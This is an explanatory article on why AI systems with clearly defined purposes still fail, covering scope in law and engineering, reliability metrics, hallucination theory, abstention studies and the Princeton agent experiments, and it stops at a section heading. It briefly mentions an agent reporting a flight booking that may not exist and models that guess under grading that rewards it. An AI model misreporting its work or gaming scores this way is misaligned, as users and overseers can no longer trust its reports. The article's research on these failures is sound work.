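# Why AI systems remain unreliable in complex real-world tasks even when their purpose is clearly defined

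## What a defined scope fixes and what it leaves open

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank patients by urgency, handle refunds and drive taxis. Before such a system is deployed, someone normally writes down what it is for, who will use it and under what conditions. This statement is the system's defined scope, and it is the starting point for testing, selling and regulating the system.

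AI systems with a clearly defined job still fail at it, sometimes on cases that a person would find easy, and users often cannot predict which cases the systems will fail on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning that the same system can do very well on a difficult standard test and fail at a basic task. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judges that existing techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

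### Three forms of scope

In European law, the scope of an AI system is its *intended purpose*. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is the company or public body that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Its documents determine the purpose, including sales material as well as technical documentation. One example of an intended purpose is triage in an emergency department, where staff decide which patients a doctor must see first. Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems for this purpose. The act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. It uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for departures from that purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour.

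The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices against their *intended use*. It cleared a version of EyeArt, software that detects diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina) in photographs of the eye (FDA, 2023). The software's general intended use is screening eye images for retinal disease, but its detailed indications are much narrower. They restrict it to adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to three named camera models. The operator supplies two images of each eye, centred on specified points, at a resolution of at least 1.69 megapixels. The software can return only positive, negative or ungradable for each of two grades of disease. The previous version worked with two of the three cameras, and the manufacturer, Eyenuk, ran a clinical study with the third before adding it.

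For automated vehicles, a defined scope is usually called an *operational design domain*. The British standards body's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023) gives the standard engineering definition, which is the set of operating conditions, such as places, weather, hours and kinds of road, that a particular driving system is designed for. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which describes the company's driverless taxis in California, covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours of the day and all rain and fog within a mapped area. It excludes driverless trips when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", in practice something like a safe stop.

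EyeArt's scope fixes the format of every input the software will receive. Waymo's scope sets a geographic boundary and excludes one kind of weather, but it still allows almost anything that can happen on a Californian street.

### From a purpose to a specification

A complete specification would give the acceptable outputs for every possible input. A scope is a much smaller thing. Take a hospital triage assistant with this purpose: it assigns each adult who arrives at the emergency department one of five urgency levels, using the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs. Nothing in that sentence is especially vague. It covers, among others:

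- a man with crushing chest pain, whose nurse writes "crushing chest pain"
- the same man, when another nurse writes "tight chest, clammy" or a relative has to interpret for him
- a woman having a heart attack whose only complaints are nausea and an aching jaw
- an elderly patient with a serious infection and no fever
- a patient who is bleeding internally and whose heart tablets keep the pulse slow
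- a patient whose temperature someone has typed in Fahrenheit into a Celsius field
- an unconscious patient about whom nobody knows anything
- a patient with a sprained wrist who mentions in passing a wish to die
- a patient over whom two experienced nurses would disagree
- a patient with a disease that nobody had heard of when the developers collected their data

All of these people are inside the scope, but the sentence does not give the right urgency level for any of them. The hospital can add rules, as triage manuals do, but each rule covers cases that somebody anticipated.

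Safety engineers call this the semantic gap. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the phrase for situations that lack the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do. *Safe AI* (2022) describes it as the difference between a system's intended and specified functionality, and gives three causes. First, the surroundings may be too complex and unpredictable to describe, as patients are. Second, the system itself may be too complex and unpredictable. Third, people may hand over decisions that used to rest on something nobody could specify, such as ethical judgement or intuition, like an experienced nurse's sense that a patient "looks wrong".

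Engineers working on autonomous driving usually fix gaps case by case, adding a function for each one they find. But *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, describes the situations on real roads as an open "long tail" of a great many rare cases, with new ones continually appearing. Each added function makes the vehicle more complex and takes away some of the flexibility it needs to handle new situations. Everyday situations that human drivers handle can still cause particular difficulty.

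*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) argues that the remedy is to write better specifications. Without a specification, it is difficult or impossible to judge whether a system works as intended. If the specification is imprecise, a company may build a system around its own interpretation of a requirement and later find that the regulator interprets it differently. The survey acknowledges that precise descriptions take a great deal of effort, and that neither industry nor regulators had widely adopted formal specifications for autonomous systems at the time.

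A more practical substitute is a set of test cases. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should treat unusual cases. Writing a test forces them to decide. The guide also advises that two experts, working separately, should reach the same pass or fail verdict on a good test. That is sensible advice for building tests, but following it means leaving out the patient over whom the two nurses disagree, and the hospital still has to handle that case.

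### How language models and agents fill the gap

Developers of modern AI train a model on examples instead of writing out the missing specification, and the model's behaviour on everything else follows from what it has learned. How well evaluators can check that behaviour depends on the kind of system. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) separates systems built for one task from general-purpose ones. A task-specific system has a definite range of inputs and known right answers, so evaluators can hold back some of the data and count the errors. EyeArt is one such system. In its clinical study, graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the right answers from separate photographs, and with the older cameras the software flagged 70 of the 73 diseased eyes that it could analyse. It missed three even within this narrow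 scope, but doctors who use it can take that measured error rate into account.

A language model is a general-purpose system that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an immense amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In later stages, they reward answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematical and programming problems that a computer can check. Many recent models also produce long intermediate reasoning before the final answer.

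Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the same question can get a different answer tomorrow. Nobody trained the model for only one job, so much also depends on how a hospital or shop adapts it. Wang and colleagues point out that even when a task is well specified, the same model can behave in markedly different ways depending on its instructions and further training.

All trained systems are also exposed to *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases developers used for training or testing and the cases that turn up in use. This can happen even when the system's purpose stays exactly the same. For example, a triage model trained on one hospital's records may be used at another hospital where staff write different abbreviations, a new virus may arrive, or the department may redesign its form.

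An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. Software known as scaffolding connects the model to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, by passing its commands to them and returning the results. A refund agent might look up an order, read the shop's policy, send the money and check that the payment went through. An early mistake can affect all the later steps. What an agent reports can also differ from what it has done. Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose last message says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

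### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the average share of tasks a system gets right, while reliability is how far people can depend on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control treat reliability, and found the same four concerns in each.

*Consistency* means getting the same result when the same task runs again. The triage assistant should not rate a patient urgent on one run and routine on the next from the same notes. *Robustness* means maintaining performance when the wording, data format or surroundings change but the task stays the same. For example, the assistant should assign the same urgency level to "tight chest, clammy" as to a fuller description of the same symptoms.

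*Predictability* concerns whether anyone can tell in advance when the system will fail, and it has two parts. A system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system can have one without the other. An assistant that succeeds with 90% of patients and reports 90% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score doesn't help identify the patients it got wrong. Good discrimination makes it worthwhile to use *abstention*, where the system declines to answer and hands the doubtful case to a person.

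The last concern is *bounded harm*. Two assistants can have the same accuracy but make errors that differ greatly in severity. One wastes a doctor's time when it rates a sprain as too urgent, while the other may kill someone when it sends a heart attack patient to the back of the queue.

In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which is about how often a system fails, from reliability, which is about the nature of the failures. A modest system can therefore be very reliable within its limits, while a brilliant one can be unreliable. They argue that for unsupervised work with high stakes, accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before people stopped caring about the nature of the failures.

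### Two systems that both score 90%

Comparing *pass@k* with *pass^k* shows the difference between accuracy and consistency. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) presents them as complements and treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses pass@3 as a measure of capability and pass^3 as a measure of reliability.

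If a system succeeds on a task with probability p, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. The calculation assumes independent attempts, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) notes.

Suppose two systems each succeed on 90% of runs over 100 tasks. System A always succeeds on 90 of the tasks and always fails on the other 10, while System B has a 90% chance of success on each task. The last row below uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the probability of success on a task. The measure is 1 if repeated runs of each task always have the same outcome, and 0 if every task has a 50% chance of success.

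| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | nearly 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The chance of repeated success should be calculated for each task first, then averaged across tasks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs, for which the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. That is right if every task has the same success rate. For System A, the same method gives 0.90⁸, or about 0.43, for eight runs, but the true figure is 0.90.

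Staff can plan around System A. Once they know which ten tasks it fails, they can do those themselves and leave it the other ninety. System B has no such list because any task may fail today and succeed tomorrow, so somebody has to check all hundred results or accept about ten errors in unknown places.

This preference depends on whether people can recognise beforehand the tasks A does badly. A hospital never sees exactly the same patient twice, so it needs to know which *kinds* of patient the system gets wrong. If those patients have no visible feature in common, A's consistency is not much help.

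System B is better than A wherever results can be checked easily and dependably. If B runs eight times and a result that passes the check is kept, it completes practically every task, including the ten that A can never do. Mathematical proofs that a computer can verify allow this kind of check, as does some programming. This partly explains how a model can succeed at very hard problems and still be undependable at ordinary ones. Voting also helps. If B's errors are independent, at least two runs out of three will be right about 97% of the time. But voting can't undo a payment that an agent has already sent, and no program can verify an urgency level while the patient waits.

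### What each kind of evidence can show

Real systems lie somewhere between A and B, and finding out where takes several kinds of evidence. Theory can prove that, under stated assumptions, some error must remain however good the training, but it cannot give the error rate of a particular assistant in a particular hospital. Controlled experiments can trace a failure to its cause, because the experimenter repeats, rewords or lengthens a task and keeps everything else the same. But the experimenter also chooses the conditions, which may differ from those in real use.

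Tests on samples of real professional work more closely resemble the job, and can estimate how often a system meets a professional's standard on similar tasks. But they usually test the system without a professional using it. Only a trial with people can establish whether nurses do better with an AI assistant than without one.

Monitoring data come from systems in use, so they include the unusual cases and distribution shift that tests miss. However, they contain only what someone chose to log, and often nobody knows what the right answer would have been. An incident report can prove that a certain failure is possible and show how it happened, but it cannot give a failure rate, because many failures go unreported and the number of uneventful uses is often unknown. Surveys can show how widely people encounter unreliable systems and how they respond, but they cover only the problems people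 noticed.

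## Theory: why errors remain when the task is fully described

A hospital triage assistant would probably still make mistakes even if its developers removed every false statement from its training data and wrote down exactly what it was for. Theorists have attributed such mistakes to gaps in the training data, the way developers score models, the number of different models that fit the same data, and the limits of computation.

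### Generating text and judging it

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares generating a text without errors to classifying a finished text as valid or not. It proves that any language model can also be used as such a classifier, and that the classifier's mistakes set a lower bound on the model's own error rate.

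A finite collection of plausible texts consists of a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The classifier's input is a mixture in which half the texts come from error-free training data and half are errors picked at random from E. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and labels it an error otherwise.

This classifier can fail in two ways:

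- It labels an error as valid. The model must then give that error a probability above 1/|E|. In the mixture, the same error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.
- It labels a valid text as an error. The model must then give too little probability to a text that occurs in the training data. But training makes the total probability of all the low-scoring texts roughly match their share of the data, so the missing probability has to go to other low-scoring texts. Few of those can be valid, because there are far fewer valid texts than errors and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest of the probability falls on errors.

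Adding the two cases gives the bound:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is how much the model and the training data differ in the total probability they give to texts above the threshold. When the model answers questions, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the mixture and δ is 0.01, the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

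There is reason to expect a small δ because training rewards better predictions. If a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean a small δ, which is a much weaker property than agreement between stated confidence and success, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a small δ.

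The bound also doesn't rule out a model that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe such a program, which has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It predicts ordinary text terribly, so its δ is large. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, and may no longer constrain a model after later training. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

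### Facts that appear only once

Classification is easy when the data follow a pattern, as spelling does, but hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues relate the hallucination rate to the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once.

If a model's training data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once, perhaps in an obituary, the singleton rate is 20%. The model may have memorised those 200 birthdays, but their number indicates how many people the data missed. Alan Turing devised the underlying method, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. By this estimate, about a fifth of new birthday questions will concern people whose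 birthday the model has never seen, and a guess has one chance in 365 of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, state the result as follows. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N accounts for chance variation in which facts the data include, and it is large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. For the thousand statements above, the bound is negative, so it gives no information. With enough data, the bound is nearly exact, because the same theorem provides an algorithm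 whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since almost every capital appears many times in the training data. It doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since people tend to repeat real references in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is poorly suited to this task and less dependable than a database of titles would be.

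Letter-counting is a clearer case of poor fit. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text as tokens, which usually contain several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. This kind of error comes from the model's design, and a better design can remove it.

A triage assistant's training data will include thousands of descriptions of chest pain, but it may include only one description of the emergency treatment for a rare metabolic disease, or none. Developers can let the assistant search medical references for the missing facts, and Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucination. But sometimes a search finds nothing useful, and the model still has to guess or abstain.

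### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better policy. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores on such tests. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave a little.

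They propose telling the model, within each question, how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is above t. The table gives the expected score for a model that is 80% likely to be right.

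| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the same guess scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 on average, compared with 0.8 under ordinary grading, so the model does better by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues tried this scoring on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a one-point penalty for errors, the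 model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a confidence threshold. The evidence is also incomplete, because the experiment changed the instructions and added a check but didn't train a model under the new scoring. The claim that ordinary grading makes hallucinations persist rests on the incentive, which is clear enough, and on how common such grading is.

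### Two studies of abstention

The scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model also needs an internal signal of when to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for that signal in ten fairly small models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Some questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

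The researchers calculated a margin from each model's scores for the first token of its response. They took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The margin correctly predicted what the model did next in 97.6% of cases.

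The margin also separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones fairly well. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. These models contained information about which questions were unanswerable, but often answered them anyway.

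Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to push the margins of answerable and unanswerable questions apart, while applying pressure first to open every gate and then to close every gate. Typically, about 5% of the components resisted this pressure. Those that favour answering tend to act early in the computation, while those that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

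The researchers then trained a small separate network to make the decision from these components. It was right 81% of the time, against 69% for the models' own margins. Most of the gain came from refusing fewer answerable questions, 13% instead of 32%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, as the averages suggest, the models still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied answerable questions that the model gets wrong, which Nguyen and colleagues did not. They tested an open model, Qwen3-14B, on short factual questions without web search and compared two remedies. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model itself, with a rescaled version of the threshold rule as the reward. The second left the model unchanged and trained a *selector*, a separate component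 that estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be right and releases it only if the estimate is above the threshold.

They trained on questions from the TriviaQA collection, then tested on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from another collection, NQ-Open. The table averages the results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The confidence filter in the second row uses the original model's estimate of whether its answer is right, corrected on a separate set of questions.

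| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive, perhaps partly because of the reward. The training method compares several responses to the same question, and if all of them are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The comparison cancels this out, so the model gets no signal to be more cautious.

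The selector did much worse on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, no more than about 15% of the released answers should have been wrong. The selector released answers to 4.3% of the questions, and 34% of those were wrong. Its overall score was slightly below the zero it would have scored by never answering. Errors in the automatic marking explain some of this, because a human check of 150 responses found 40 right answers that had been marked wrong. After those corrections, the selector was still not clearly better than never answering.

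### Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Both collections consist of short factual questions in English, so a one-sentence description of the task's scope would cover both. Yet the selector's confidence was much less trustworthy on one than on the other. This is distribution shift, and a related problem, *underspecification*, helps explain why tests often fail to reveal it in advance. Many different models can fit the same training and test data equally well, and the data don't determine which one the developer gets.

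Two triage models can agree on almost every patient at the hospital that supplied the data while using different rules. One raises a patient's urgency when it finds signs of shock. The other does so when the notes contain abbreviations used by the resuscitation team, who treat most patients in shock. At a hospital without such a team, the second model misses patients who are in danger. It has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the available data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

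Ordinary testing is bad at telling these models apart. Suppose they disagree on one patient in a thousand at the first hospital. A test on 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no patient on whom they disagree. If it includes one, the two scores differ by a tenth of a percentage point, too small a gap to notice. At the second hospital, the models might disagree on one patient in ten.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known medical example, a system that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from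 patients who needed it.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google tested underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several copies of the same model on the same data and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. One model graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Its copies performed almost identically on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. This supports Eyenuk's decision to test EyeArt separately with its third camera.

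Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that training language models on likely continuations rewards text that fits its immediate surroundings, whether or not the reasoning is valid, so a model can learn what a good argument looks like without learning the rule behind it. They describe a similar imbalance in models that handle both images and text, where text dominates the training and the visual part adapts less. Kalai and colleagues point to another source of error, questions that resemble nothing common in the training data, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

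The experiments by Terven and colleagues also contain some evidence about random seeds, although they were not designed to study underspecification. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold appeared to help with two seeds and hurt with the third. The three selectors differed only in their seed, and their advantage over the confidence filter ranged from 0.016 to 0.020 points per question on TriviaQA and from 0.014 to 0.022 on NQ-Open. The spread is more than twice as wide on NQ-Open, where the questions were unfamiliar, as D'Amour's results would suggest, but three seeds and 500 questions are too few to be conclusive.

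Developers can rule out some of the bad models by collecting data from more hospitals and testing on deliberately unusual cases. Underspecification means only that a model with a good score on familiar data could still be a bad one.

### Claims that error is unavoidable in principle

Some researchers go further and claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base their proof on *diagonalisation*, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. It takes four steps:

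1. Put the models in a list. The list may be infinite, provided that a computer program can generate it, and one such list contains every existing language model at every stage of its training.
2. Put all possible questions in a second list.
3. Record what the first model answers to the first question, what the second model answers to the second question, and so on.
4. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than the recorded answer.

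Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the correct answer to the nth question instead differs from the answers of the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that for any such list of models, there is some set of correct answers that none of them fully reproduces. Xu and colleagues construct those answers to make the models fail, and the answers have no connection to medicine or refunds. They reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. That follows for a machine expected to reproduce every computable function, but not for a triage assistant, which only has to choose among five urgency levels.

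Xu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge, for instance from a database. It also does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach, which include most ordinary work.

A second argument uses a problem that people do encounter. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Mohsin and colleagues use this to show that any model forced to answer yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the correct answers to those in a table, use the model for the rest, and solve Turing's problem. A programmer who asks a coding assistant whether a loop will finish is asking this kind of question, though most loops in practice are easy.

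Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that the number of failures matters less than their probability. For example, in an endless list of questions, question 1 might come up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but a user would ask one of them less than once in a million questions.

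Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

This is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, but it has little practical use for a hospital. The algorithm in the proof memorises questions and answers, so it works only if its training data include nearly every question up to a certain length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues say that the method is only a tool for the proof, and that the required data can be huge unless one assumes more about language.

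They also assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions a model gets in use. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes instead that a model will meet cases its training did not cover. On that view, hallucination is a by-product of generalising from old cases to new ones, which is also what makes a model useful. The open-world assumption fits an emergency department better.

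### Whether abstention avoids the problem

A system that may abstain does not have to be wrong, which seems to be an easy answer to the impossibility proofs. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and Kalai and colleagues describe a database and calculator that answer some questions and never make up an answer.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, worked out the consequences of this. In a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Ideally, a program would answer "yes" to every statement with a proof, "no" to every statement with a disproof, and abstain only on the rest.

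Logicians proved decades ago that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. A program that always stops and never gives a false answer must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved, not only on those that can't.

The requirement to stop is essential. A program with unlimited time could search through all possible proofs and eventually settle every statement that can be proved or disproved. On any other statement it would search forever, and a person waiting would not know whether it would ever answer.

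Imamura notes that the theorem does not apply to some domains. For example, an algorithm can in principle settle every statement in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. But Xu and colleagues point out that the time required can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the statement.

The reply is therefore logically correct. A system can avoid false answers by answering less, though in some domains it must then decline questions it could have answered correctly. But unless something outside the model can check the answer, the decision to abstain is itself a prediction and can be wrong. The selector that answered only 4.3% of NQ-Open questions still got a third of those answers wrong.

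Abstaining also does more harm in some jobs than in others. A triage assistant that passes 70% of patients to a nurse still gives the hospital a little help with the other 30%. A driverless car in the middle of a junction cannot pass the decision to someone else, and stopping may be the wrong choice.

### From a bound to an error rate

Turning the singleton bound into an error rate for a triage assistant would require knowing how often each relevant fact appears in the training data and how far later training has moved the model from its base version. Even then, the bound would cover only errors about arbitrary facts, not those caused by misread notes or faulty reasoning. The impossibility theorems are compatible with an error on one patient in ten or one in ten million. For an agent, the rate also depends on how errors accumulate over many steps.

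The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of ordinary patients wrong and 30% of patients with unusual symptoms. At a hospital where 2% of patients have unusual symptoms, its overall error rate is 1.6%. At one where 20% do, the rate is 6.8%. The model and its declared purpose are the same at both hospitals, and the percentages can only be found by measurement.

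## Experiments that repeat and reword the same task

The most direct way to measure a system's reliability is to run it several times on the same task, with the same tools and the same right answer, and count the successes. In a variant of this experiment, the experimenter changes only surface details, such as the wording of the request or the names of the fields in a database, so the right answer stays the same.

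### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, supplied 165 questions that take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People typically answer over 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service. A language model plays an airline customer, and the model being tested has to look up bookings, follow the airline's rules and make any changes or refunds. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The researchers used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

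Each agent went through several conditions:

- *Repetition.* The agent attempted every task five times.
- *Rewording.* GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- *Changed surroundings.* The researchers altered data formats and the names of fields, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".
- *Technical faults.* The testing software injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into 20% of calls.

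After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read records of what the agents did and judged whether they had broken rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

### From runs to scores

*Outcome consistency* is again the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is now the share of an agent's five runs that succeeded. For a task solved in four of five runs, p̂ is 0.8 and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task solved in three of five runs scores 0.04.

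An early version of the paper had a mistake in this formula. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 uses the corrected formula.

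An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a high score does not always indicate good performance. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten other agents. Measuring consistency over five runs also makes agents look somewhat steadier than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average because chance produces some lopsided results.

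*Prompt robustness* is a ratio, capped at 1:

accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on the original wording

If paraphrasing the tasks lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, its score is the ratio of the two, 0.85. This ratio can miss some sensitivity to wording. If paraphrasing made an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy would stay the same and it would score a perfect 1.

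To measure *calibration*, the researchers sorted tasks into groups, or bins, by the agent's stated confidence:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, ȳ_b is the success rate in the bin and c̄_b is the average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 45 (75%) right, then reports 60% confidence on another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second by 0, so the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

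*Discrimination* is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent with uninformative confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

### What improved and what barely did

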